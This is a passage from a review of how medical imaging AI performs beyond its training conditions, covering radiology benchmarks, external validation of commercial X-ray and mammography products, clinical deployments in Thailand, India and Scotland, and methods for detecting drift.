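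*The Illusion of Readiness* (Microsoft Research, 2025) reported similar problems in six leading models tested on six medical benchmarks. The models often answered correctly even when researchers removed essential images, and trivial changes to a question's wording could reverse an answer. The paper warns that newer models may be at least as fragile as older ones, despite higher scores.

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark of 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. A reverse image search found none of them in public datasets. Every image came with the same instructions, which avoided textual clues. Each reader had to name one specific diagnosis, with half a point for a partly correct answer. The models tested were those available in August 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

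| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The radiologists' score shows that the images contained enough information for a diagnosis, so the models did not fail for lack of it. But two radiologists had chosen the cases from kinds they had seen in the previous five years, and had excluded any without a clear answer. This favours human readers, because it leaves out images that radiologists find ambiguous. The trainees' overall score of 45% is also uncertain, because the paper reports that they scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, which would average 56%. The models' scores do not have this problem, and the best model scored far below the trainees on either figure.

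*NeuroVLM-Bench* (2026) also tested models from 2025 and found a similar weakness with brain images. The models had difficulty with diagnosis, and every model did worst at identifying the specific subtype of a disease.

### Scanner changes and rare diseases

In the brain-scan experiment by Mårtensson and colleagues, images from unfamiliar machines reduced the first network's agreement with the neuroradiologist more than unfamiliar diseases did. The network had learned only from healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease or its early stages. At the European clinics, its agreement was 0.63 for patients with Lewy body dementia and 0.69 for patients with dementia from Parkinson's disease, but only 0.51 for Alzheimer's patients.

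Part of the explanation is that the patients with unfamiliar diseases had less shrinkage, and the network's tendency to rate shrinkage too low mattered most in severe cases. New diseases were also easy to handle in this task because shrinkage looks much the same whatever causes it, and the network did not have to name the cause. Mårtensson and colleagues expect a network trained to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people to misdiagnose Lewy body dementia as Alzheimer's. So software that measures something visible may work on a disease that was not in its training data, but software that chooses from a list of diagnoses cannot be right if the disease is not on the list.

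Scanner changes are also easier to prepare for than unfamiliar diseases. A developer can vary the brightness, colour or noise of training images without knowing which machine a hospital will buy, and in the experiments this recovered part of the lost accuracy, but nobody can alter an image of a healthy lung to resemble a disease they know nothing about. A new scanner also affects every image a hospital takes with it, so a few dozen labelled cases can show that something is wrong. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a collection the size of Boston's (357,000 films) would contain only about 36 examples, even if every film came from a different patient. Most hospitals would have too few examples to test a model, let alone train one.

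General-purpose models might compensate for this shortage by learning about rare diseases from textbooks and case reports. In the 2025 results, this knowledge was not yet enough to recognise difficult cases from an image alone. Diagnostic scores have risen since, and testing current models on the same 50 images would show how much of that improvement extends to images. If the models now matched the radiologists, that would be good evidence against the intrinsic-limit view for diseases that medical texts describe, but it would not show how the models handle a disease that nobody has described.

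## Tests of finished models at other hospitals

A hospital that buys a diagnostic product receives a finished model. External validation tests such a model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. The testers freeze the network, run it on the new images and compare its results with a reference standard, the best evidence they have of which patients are ill. A strict test also freezes the operating threshold, because a model can have a good AUC and a badly placed threshold, as Google's mammography system did in London.

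### How an external test works

*Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested a product at three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. The product looks for seven findings on chest X-rays and reports each one as present if its score reaches 0.50. The researchers kept that threshold, made no local adjustments, and used X-rays from 940 adults who had also had a CT scan, which shows the chest in far more detail. For conditions that change quickly, the X-ray and CT scan had to be no more than two days apart.

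Radiologists who had not seen the software's results used the CT scan to decide what each patient had, then checked whether each finding was visible on the X-ray. Only visible findings counted as disease, and a detection counted as correct only if the software also marked the right place. The software found 91% of fractures, 90% of collapsed lungs and 77% of nodules and masses, but only 64% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. For consolidation, a dense shadow that often means pneumonia, its sensitivity was 77% and its specificity 82%. Among these patients, that means roughly one false alarm for every correct detection.

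The choice of reference standard can change such figures as much as a change of hospital. Suppose CT shows a disease in 100 patients, and radiologists can see it on the X-rays of 70 of them. The software flags 63 of those 70 and 5 of the other 30. Its sensitivity is 68% measured against CT, but 90% measured against radiologists who saw only the X-rays, and the five patients whose disease only the software caught then count as false alarms. The first figure matters to a patient deciding how far to trust a clear result. The second is fairer to the software, which can't be expected to find disease that an X-ray doesn't show. Basar and colleagues measured something close to the second, but used CT to keep the radiologists from missing disease that was visible on the X-rays.

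Patient selection also affects the result. Doctors do not order CT scans at random, and Basar and colleagues warn that their patients may have had more disease, and more complex disease, than most people who have a chest X-ray. This could raise or lower the measured accuracy, because advanced disease is easier to see but a film with several abnormalities is harder to read. The researchers also excluded 68 patients whose X-ray or CT scan was incomplete or technically inadequate, and one might expect software to fail on poor films.

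Even a sample of 940 patients includes few cases of the rarer findings. Only 21 patients had a visible collapsed lung, so the 90% sensitivity reflects two misses, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 97%. The researchers had only the software's yes-or-no answers, not the underlying scores, so they could not calculate an AUC. The poor result for atelectasis could therefore come from either the threshold or how the software ranked the patients.

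### What the reviews found

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 studies, published between January 2015 and April 2021, that tested 86 algorithms on outside data. Seventy of the 86 did worse on that data than on their developers' own test data. The table gives the number of algorithms in each range, calculated from percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms*.

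| Change in AUC on outside data | Algorithms (of 86) |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the outside datasets were generally smaller than the ones used in development. With 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, a model whose true AUC is 0.90 will score between about 0.84 and 0.96 in 95% of tests. But chance produces rises about as often as falls, and performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms while rising by that much for four, so most of the large falls need another explanation.

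Distribution shift is the obvious explanation for the drop in scores at other hospitals, but publishing only the best-scoring of many models could also produce a drop. The reviews cannot separate the two causes because they compare only internal and external scores. Testing the models on new patients from the original hospital would show how much of the drop occurs without a change of hospital.

The other large review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022), known as RAISE, covered 535 studies published from 2015 to 2019. Only 169 used any external validation. Of those that tested at outside institutions, 77 allowed a direct comparison with internal results. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. In 60 of the 77 studies, the fall was 10% or less. The average is only a rough guide because the studies used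 different measures, including AUC, accuracy and the overlap between the software's outline of an organ and an expert's.

A model whose AUC falls by about 6%, from 0.90 to a still respectable-looking 0.85, makes 50% more ranking errors. Given one healthy patient and one ill patient, it ranks the healthy one as more likely to be ill 15% of the time, up from 10%.

Labels may also account for part of the fall. Two-thirds of the RAISE studies used the radiologist's report as the reference standard, and only 9% used a pathologist's finding. Reporting habits differ between hospitals, and Cohen, Hashir and colleagues attributed such losses for chest X-rays to these differences.

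Publication bias works in the opposite direction. Kelly, Judge and colleagues suspected it because so many published models did well both at the hospitals where they were developed and elsewhere. A team whose model does much worse at a second hospital may never publish the result, or may change the model first. If so, the true average loss is larger than 6%.

Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics that might explain why some algorithms lost more performance than others and found none, so a buyer cannot use their review to identify models likely to perform well at other hospitals. The losses may still be predictable, because the studies covered many diseases and body parts and, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, often reported their methods poorly, which could have hidden a pattern. They also advise caution about algorithms that did better on outside data, because the test may have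 included patients from the training data or the outside images may not have been representative.

External testing offers little protection when the research is poor in other ways. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies and judged that none had produced a model fit for clinical use. That result is much worse than an average loss of 6%, but it concerns flaws in how researchers built and tested the models. It is evidence of bad practice under time pressure, which the engineering-gap view predicts, and provides little evidence about what a carefully built model could do.

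### Tests of products on sale

Both large reviews stop in April 2021 or earlier and cover algorithms from the research literature. Hospitals are more interested in products they can buy. It matters who tests those products, because a manufacturer can choose the hospitals, the patients and when to publish.

*Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, a review of breast-screening software up to December 2020, found 13 studies with 148,361 patients, and ten of the studies tested commercial products. In three of the five that compared software alone with radiologists, the software had the higher AUC, by 0.02 to 0.13. But all 13 were retrospective, and there were concerns about patient selection in nine studies and about the reference standard in nine. Only two studies obtained outcomes from a regional cancer registry, which records cancers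 wherever doctors diagnose them. Without such a record, if the software and the radiologists all miss a woman's cancer and another hospital later diagnoses it, the study may count her as healthy and the software's result as correct.

Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*, gave a commercial product and 26 radiologists the same X-rays. British radiologists must pass an examination in which they read 30 X-rays in 35 minutes and get at least 27 right. The college would not release past examinations, so the researchers used ten mock examinations that one of them had written for trainees. All 26 radiologists had passed the real examination within the previous year. The mock examinations were probably harder than the real one, since the average radiologist passed only four of the ten.

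The French company Milvue made the product and trained it on more than 600,000 chest and limb X-rays to detect seven findings. On the films it could interpret, it was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the average radiologist, and it passed two of the ten papers. It found almost the same share of abnormalities as the radiologists (83.6% against 84.1%) but correctly identified fewer of the normal films as normal (75.2% against 87.3%). These false alarms were its weakness, and would have sent many healthy people for further care if a hospital had let it act alone.

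Films that were hard for radiologists also tended to be hard for the software. It was right on 134 of the 148 films that more than 90% of radiologists read correctly, and on 10 of the 20 that most radiologists got wrong. All 26 radiologists and the software missed the same small defect in an ankle bone. Part of the difficulty must therefore lie in the films, which limits any reader. But that difficulty doesn't explain the software's 14 errors on films that nearly every radiologist read correctly. Ten of these were false alarms, including a fracture reported on a child's shoulder that all 26 radiologists had recognised as normal.

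The examination also included X-rays of the skull, spine and abdomen, which the product was not certified to read. It declined 41 of these films but read another, a normal abdominal X-ray of a child, as showing a possible collapsed lung. The researchers tried several ways of marking the declined films. When they marked them all as wrong, as an examiner would, the product's accuracy fell to 68.7% and it passed no papers. This marking is fair in an examination but a poor guide to safety, because a hospital would want the software to decline such films and pass them to a radiologist.

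The software made a more worrying error on a hip X-ray from a patient with Paget's disease, which thickens and distorts bone. Of the 26 radiologists, 25 recognised the disease, but the software classified the film as normal because it had not been trained to detect Paget's. It had recognised nearly all the unfamiliar body parts, but here only the disease was unfamiliar. Shi and colleagues had produced the same kind of error in the laboratory by removing diseases from the training data. A single film cannot show how common such errors are. It also does not show that people cope better with diseases that are new to them, because the radiologists had probably learned about Paget's disease during their training.

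*Evaluation of commercial AI algorithms for the detection of fractures* (Luiken, Lemke and colleagues, 2025) compared products from Gleamer, AZmed and Radiobotics on adult X-rays at a single centre. According to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*, all three did moderately to very well on straightforward fractures but had limited accuracy when there were several fractures or a dislocation. The researchers concluded that such products were "not yet robust enough for stand-alone diagnosis".

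A Radiobotics product did better in a test on consecutive patients at three European hospitals. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* says this suggests that the software generalises robustly. The two results are compatible because most patients with a fracture have a simple one, so a product can do well at many hospitals and still be unreliable for the few patients with complicated injuries.

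Products for the same task can also differ widely. In May 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *Digital X-Ray* summarised a comparison of seven devices for lung cancer, in which three led to more tumours being detected and four to fewer. So good results for one company's product are weak evidence about a competitor's.

### A test across 26 countries

The best published evidence that a product can work almost anywhere comes from a study with close ties to its manufacturer. In *Performance of a complete AI radiographic suite across 258,373 X-rays from 26 countries*, Cohen, Quertani and colleagues (2026) tested a set of programs from AZmed, one of the companies in the comparison by Luiken and colleagues. For injuries to bones and joints, the sensitivity was 97.4%, the specificity 96.4% and the AUC 0.983. For chest X-rays, the figures were 96.7%, 87.9% and 0.978. The researchers found no significant drop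 in any group defined by age, sex or country. The images came from 100 medical centres, and SimonMed (2026) adds in a press release that the study excluded no films for poor quality.

SimonMed, an American chain of imaging centres, has been AZmed's partner since 2023 and supplied the data behind AZmed's 2024 clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to detect fractures in children. SimonMed's chief medical officer was the study's senior author. Another author, P. Beaumel, appears to be the Pauline Beaumel whom a related study lists as working at AZmed. People with an interest in the outcome helped to design and run the test, though that does not make the results false.

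The related study, *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies* (Sultan, Beaumel and colleagues, 2026), tested AZmed's software on 21,581 X-rays from 52 centres. Two experts read each X-ray, and a third settled disagreements. The experts did not see the software's results, but they also had no CT scans, patient histories or later examinations, so any disease they overlooked counted as absent, as in the invented example above.

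With that reference standard, the software's sensitivity was at least 94.5% for each of 18 findings, including atelectasis. The product that Basar and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 64% for atelectasis. The two studies used different software and different patients, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the reference standard. Still, a buyer who compared the two figures without reading the methods could easily conclude that one product was far better.

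The participating centres may also be unrepresentative. Sultan and colleagues mention that some had switched on an optional setting in the software and others had not, which implies that at least some were already customers. Hospitals where a product does badly in a trial period are less likely to buy it, so a study of its customers will tend to leave them out. SimonMed, for example, chose AZmed after an evaluation across its outpatient network, and reports a sensitivity of 98.5% from the first deployment there. Even if the films in a study of customers are new to the model, the hospitals may not be a fair sample of those that might buy it next.

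The results for dislocations show why independent tests matter. *X-Ray AI Software Gets Expanded FDA Clearance for Detecting Joint Effusions* (Hall, 2026) reports that AZmed's software found 93.4% of dislocations in the 26-country study, with a specificity of 96.7%. Luiken and colleagues had earlier found limited accuracy on dislocations for all three products they tested, including AZmed's. The company may have improved its software between the two studies, or the patients in Munich may have had more difficult injuries. In May 2026 the FDA extended the product's clearance to dislocations. NICE, Britain's health-technology assessor, had been more cautious in January 2025. According to AZmed's *AI for X-rays*, NICE saw potential benefit and low clinical risk in using such products in urgent care but wanted further evidence.

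### What a modest average loss implies

Supporters of the engineering-gap view can fairly point out that most models keep most of their accuracy at other hospitals. The typical loss is 6%, and it would be much larger if learning by association were useless outside the training hospital. High accuracy has now been reported for the strongest models in many countries. The evidence comes largely from people with commercial ties, but no theoretical result rules out such accuracy.

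If the intrinsic-limit view were right about rare cases, we would still expect a modest average loss. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 ill patients, and 20 of them have a form of the disease that was absent from the training data. The model finds 95% of the other 980 and misses all 20. Its overall sensitivity is 93.1% instead of 95%, a difference that most testers would attribute to chance. External validation on ordinary patients mainly measures how well a model performs with a new scanner, new staff and a new mix of common diseases. To test the intrinsic-limit view, researchers would have to collect unusual cases on purpose and report them separately, as Shelmerdine and colleagues did on a very small scale.

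A gain of 4% for one model and a loss of 44% for another could mean that hospitals differ greatly, or that some models are much worse than others. Tests of one model at several hospitals give better evidence. Mårtensson and colleagues' first brain-scan network, for example, did far worse at one unfamiliar clinic than at another.

Testing at more hospitals reduces the risk that one good result will mislead a buyer, but a handful is not enough. If a model fails badly at one hospital in ten, a test at three randomly chosen hospitals will miss the problem 73% of the time, and a test at ten will miss it 35% of the time. A test at 100 would almost certainly include several of the failures, which is the main advantage of a study as large as the one by Cohen, Quertani and colleagues. But researchers have to analyse each centre separately to find them. If a model's sensitivity is 98% at nine centres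 in a country and 80% at a tenth, and all ten are the same size, the national figure is still 96.2%.

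## Observations of systems in clinical use

External validation tests a finished model on existing images. Once a hospital installs the software, nurses take photographs in whatever light they have, radiologists react to the software's marks, and engineers upgrade the scanners.

### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

American hospitals used computer-aided detection (CAD) for years before deep learning. This software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist will look at them again. The FDA approved it for breast screening in the late 1990s. The early studies in its favour were laboratory studies that measured how often it marked cancers on selected mammograms, according to AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*.

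In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 American sites. Seven sites began using computer-aided detection (CAD) during the study, so the team could compare results before and after. NEJM Clinician reports that specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 healthy women. The share of positive mammograms that led to a cancer diagnosis fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. According to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, biopsies rose by 19.7%, but radiologists found cancer at the same rate as before. Sensitivity rose slightly, but Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* reports that the increase was not statistically significant.

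Seven sites is a small sample, and other researchers disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which a single radiologist found more cancers with CAD than without it and recalled only slightly more women. Hospitals kept buying the software. The share of American screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% by 2012, though part of that rise reflects the move from film to digital machines.

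*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) made a much larger comparison, using more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. According to MDedge, sensitivity was 85.3% with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. By then CAD was adding $400 million a year to the national cost of mammography, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute.

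Neither study assigned women to CAD at random, so the mammograms read with it may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. CAD is also a different technology from deep learning, so its record is weak evidence of how a modern network performs on images from an unfamiliar scanner. It is better evidence that a program can mark most cancers in laboratory tests without making the radiologists who use it more accurate, perhaps because of how they respond to its marks. Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of mammograms to establish this, and no single hospital could have seen it in its own results.

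### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tested its eye-screening software there. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to a specialist, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give one in less than ten minutes, and its accuracy had been above 90% in earlier tests. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system in eleven clinics and interviewed them for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

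The system often gave no result. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any picture below a certain standard to protect its accuracy. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose pictures failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. The system processed images on remote computers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and her clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

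The failure in the Thai clinics, which people often cite as a case of medical AI breaking down outside the laboratory, was in the service, since the study doesn't report that the model gave wrong diagnoses. The system deferred as its designers intended, meaning that it passed a case to a clinician when the model was judged unfit to decide it. Refusing a blurred picture is much safer than guessing, but the patient then has to miss a day's work and make a journey, and some patients presumably won't go. A laboratory test that leaves out poor pictures, or counts only the ones the model accepts, would miss both the refusals and their effects on patients.

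Most of the causes were ordinary and fixable. The Google team began working with local staff on new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgment in borderline cases, and considered adjusting the model to tolerate imperfect pictures. This supports the engineering-gap view for problems with picture quality, but not for unfamiliar diseases, because a quality check would accept a sharp, well-lit photograph of a disease the model has never seen.

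### Later results from Thailand and India

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy directly in a larger Thai study, which followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system gave its result on the spot, and a regional retina specialist then checked every image as a safeguard. For disease that threatens sight, sensitivity was 91.4% for the system and 84.8% for the specialists, and specificity was about 95% for both. So a model can work well in clinics in a country far from its developers, at least on the common disease it was built for.

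The study excluded patients already diagnosed with serious diabetic eye disease and those for whom staff could not photograph either eye. Of the remaining patients, 31.5% received a referral for disease, an unreadable image or poor eyesight. Yuan and Lee (2022) point out in their comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, that possible benefits, such as more patients attending their referrals, remained unproven. They also note that the graders who normally work in the Thai programme are not retina specialists, so a service that paired the software with them might be less accurate than the study suggests. Nobody had yet validated a solution to the problems with cameras and internet connections.

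The same system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated it on random samples of images drawn about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image. The team, which included staff of Google and its sister company Verily, kept the 4,537 images on which the graders reached agreement.

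On images clear enough to grade, the system had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for the severe stages of the disease. It rated four severe cases as moderate, but patients with moderate disease are also referred, so every patient with severe disease in the sample was sent to an ophthalmologist. Brant and colleagues therefore report a clinically important miss rate of 0%. That figure comes from 146 patients, and zero misses in a sample that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. They estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with severe disease. At a 2% miss rate, it would also have missed roughly 450.

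Unreadable images were still common. The system could not grade 20.9% of the sample, while the ophthalmologists could not grade 13.1%, so they could read some of the images it rejected. Among patients over 60, the system rejected 32.5%. Brant and colleagues suggest that clouding inside the eye and pupils that do not open fully may be the cause. They also explain that the rejection threshold is adjustable and that the developers chose a strict one to give the diagnostic model better images. A looser threshold would send fewer people on unnecessary journeys, but the model would probably be less accurate on the additional images.

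Brant and colleagues sampled images from all the patients the system had screened, including those with negative results, so they could look for missed disease without waiting for anyone to go blind. They believe theirs is the first large report of this kind for any approved AI device in ophthalmology, although the FDA cleared the first such device in 2018.

### An upgrade to mammography machines in Scotland

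The clearest published example of drift, a distribution shift that builds up over time at one site, comes from breast screening in the Grampian region of Scotland. Researchers there ran a commercial program called Mia retrospectively on the mammograms of 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019, so the results did not affect anyone's care. Mia had European regulatory approval, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had trained it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's. Hologic made all five Grampian machines, but Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia on their model, the Selenia Dimensions.

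The program gives each woman a score from 0 to 1, and its maker had set the threshold for recall at 0.1117. At that threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service itself had recalled 5.0%. Its AUC was 0.95, which means it was good at ranking women by risk, but far too many of them scored above the threshold.

The researchers gave the maker a sample of Grampian mammograms with known outcomes, and the maker returned a new threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, each on a different date. Using records stored with the images, the researchers traced the jumps to software upgrades. Engineers had upgraded those four machines from version 1.7 to version 1.8, and each jump coincided with an upgrade. The AI program had not changed, but it would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women in a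 month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. Because the four dates differed, a change in the women attending or in the season is a very unlikely explanation.

The upgrade did not affect the radiologists and other staff who read the same images. The first reader's sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and specificity was 95.1% before and 95.6% after. This is some evidence for what Ng and Bratt had assumed without data, that people cope with this kind of change, though only 66 of the cancers came after the upgrade. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* suggests why the readers did so well. It mentions an upgrade, possibly the same one, after which an AI program recalled about four times as many women. That upgrade had altered the sharpness of the images, but people could hardly see the difference.

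One threshold could not suit both versions, so the maker produced two, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. Few cancer cases were available from after the upgrade, so the researchers had to supply 35 more to make the second threshold reliable. They then tested both thresholds on 45,444 screens that had not been used to set them.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, of 303 found at screening |
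|---|---|---|
| Program, original threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 (98.3%) |
| Program, two new thresholds | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 (91.4%) |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |

Recalibration spared about 16,000 women a recall, but the program would no longer have flagged 21 cancers. Its recall rate also remained above that of human readers. Under British standards, a recall rate below 9% is acceptable for the whole service, after two people have read each mammogram and a third has settled their disagreements. The researchers concluded that the program would work best together with human readers, as its maker also recommends.

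With the new thresholds, the program would also have recalled 47 of 138 women who later had an interval cancer (a cancer diagnosed between a negative screen and the next scheduled one). The benefit is smaller than it looks, because recalling 13% of women at random would have included about 18 of them. Further tests on the recalled women might also have found nothing, since in some cases experts could see no lesion on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight.

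This case provides evidence for both views of why models fail. New thresholds fixed most of the problem without retraining the network, so the failure was not built into it. But the program had been trained on images from four manufacturers and still failed on a new equipment model and a routine upgrade from one of them, and someone had to notice the change before it could be corrected.

### The same machine, another company's software

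Google's mammography system also had trouble with the same machine, the Selenia Dimensions. In the part of their study that used older images, Kelly and colleagues found that the system would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. Two companies' separately trained networks thus both gave higher scores to images from the newer machine. A hospital that replaces one of these machines with the other should therefore expect trouble from any such product until it has tested the product on images from the replacement.

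The team running the silent London trial reset the AI's thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. At one service the new threshold met this target, with the AI recalling 6.7% of women and the reader 4.7%. At the other, the AI still recalled 10% and the reader 4.7%. Kelly and colleagues attribute the need for a reset to the eight-year gap between the images used to set the original thresholds and the trial. In that time the services had bought new machines, and the human readers had begun to recall fewer healthy women. Kelly and colleagues expect that a new threshold can compensate for moderate drift, but that a large change in how images are made may require retraining.

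Changes of this kind are routine. According to the national audit, each model of mammography machine in Britain ran between two and seven software versions over 14 months. One medical physics department followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six versions in use at the same time. One screening unit's image processing, apparently set up specially for it, differed from that of every other Siemens machine in the survey. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) notes that the makers of AI products also update them regularly, and Brant and colleagues warn that an update meant to improve a model can make it worse.

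### How hospitals can watch for drift

A hospital can look for drift in the images, in the model's scores, or in what happens to the patients. In each case it compares recent data with data from a period when the model was known to work.

The simplest check on the images is to read the information each machine stores with them, including its software version. In Grampian this was enough to identify the cause. The check is harder than it should be because manufacturers store the details of their image processing in different places. The national audit started with 93 fields that might be relevant, and found that a single Hologic field could contain up to 145 entries. Software can also measure properties of the images themselves, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, and raise an alarm when the averages change. But whoever sets up the check has to choose which properties to measure, and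 the network may depend on others. An alarm may also be false, since many visible changes do not affect the diagnosis.

Physicists who test mammography machines already photograph a plastic test object at regular visits. The object stays the same, so any change in its image must come from the machine and not from the patients. However, image processing may affect plastic differently from breast tissue.

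Scores are easier to monitor because they are available immediately and need no diagnoses, and the hospital only has to count the patients above the threshold. But small changes are hard to distinguish from random variation. If a service screens *n* women and recalls a share *p* of them, the standard error of its recall rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 300 women a week and a true rate of 5%, that is 1.3 percentage points, so the weekly rate will usually fall between 2.5% and 7.5%. A threefold rise would be obvious within a week, but a rise from 5% to 7% would take about a month to stand out. Recall rates in real services vary even more because the mix of women changes, and Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week.

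Steady model output can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients a month, 100 of whom have pneumonia. Its model flags 90 of those 100 and also 90 of the 900 healthy patients, for a total of 180. Then a new disease arrives, as COVID-19 did in 2020, and 100 of the patients who would have been healthy now have it. The model wasn't trained on the new disease, so it flags only 10 of them, the same share as among healthy people. The total is still 180 (90 + 10 + 80), so the hospital's chart of alerts stays flat while the model misses 90 patients with the new disease each month.

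Checking the model against diagnoses might not reveal a new disease if the hospital checks only for what the model was built to find, because its sensitivity for ordinary pneumonia would still be 90%. Checking the images might work if the new disease changes them in a way the check measures. If the disease looked like pneumonia on an X-ray, as COVID-19 often did, the model would flag many of the patients and staff would notice the rise in alerts. But they could not tell from the scores alone whether the cause was a new disease, a bad winter for pneumonia, or a new X-ray machine.

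The hospital cares most about outcomes, but they arrive late. Kelly and colleagues allowed 39 months to find out which women in their older images had cancer. In the London trial they had no such information after two weeks, so they used the recall rate instead. Cancers are also rare. Screening found cancer in 73 of the trial's 9,266 women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 150 to 200 such cancers. At the trial's rate, a service that screens 1,200 women a month would need about 16 months to find 150, and much longer to find that many in each ethnic group.

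When a model clears patients without anyone else looking, the hospital soon learns about its false alarms, because doctors examine those patients, but may never learn about the disease it missed. Having experts grade a random sample, as Brant and colleagues did, can reveal these misses, but it is expensive and the numbers are small. Their 146 severe cases average about eight a quarter. If the system's sensitivity had dropped from 97% to 80% for one quarter, that quarter's sample would have had a roughly even chance of containing no more than one missed case. Their published result combines four and a half years of data, so a bad quarter could go unnoticed.

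These checks are most useful together. If scores from one machine jump on the day its software is updated, the update is probably the cause. A hospital still needs someone to check the charts, with the authority to switch the model off. The Grampian researchers doubted that many screening centres had enough data or expertise to reset a threshold themselves, and suggested a national system to do it for them.

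### Recalls and incident reports

A manufacturer that finds a fault in a medical device can recall it, which for software often just means sending out a correction. Regulators also collect reports of malfunctions and injuries. These records include products that no researcher has studied, but an error appears in them only if someone notices it, traces it to the software and reports it.

The failures described above would probably have left few records there. In the Thai clinics, the system rejected poor images as designed, so there was no malfunction to report. In Grampian, the mammography machines and the AI program each worked as intended, and the fault came from combining them. With CAD, each unnecessary biopsy looked like ordinary caution, and the harm became visible only when researchers compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms.

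Missed disease is even harder to trace. A woman whose cancer the software missed may not find out for two or three years, and if a radiologist also read her mammogram as normal, the hospital will most likely attribute the miss to human error. Even when someone reports a software error, they may record only that the result was wrong. To show that a distribution shift was the cause, an investigator would need the original images, the software versions of both the scanner and the model, and evidence that the model performs better on familiar images.

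Some errors are lost at each step of the reporting process, and these losses multiply. If staff noticed one error in five, traced half of those to the software and reported a fifth of the errors they traced, the regulator would hear about one error in 50, and ten reports would represent 500 errors. Nobody knows the real fractions, and they surely differ between hospitals, so a product may have many reports simply because its users are attentive.

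A low count is just as hard to interpret without knowing how often people use the product. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million American patients in which doctors had billed for AI eye screening only 3,440 times between 2019 and 2023. With so little use, even a poor product might have drawn hardly any complaints.

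## Prospective studies and randomised trials

A randomised trial can show whether patients did better with a program than they would have without it, which incident reports cannot, because chance decides who gets the program and the two groups should otherwise be alike. A trial also takes place in a working service, where staff react to the software, some images fail and clinics run out of appointments. Researchers can follow everyone, including people whom both the software and the doctors cleared.

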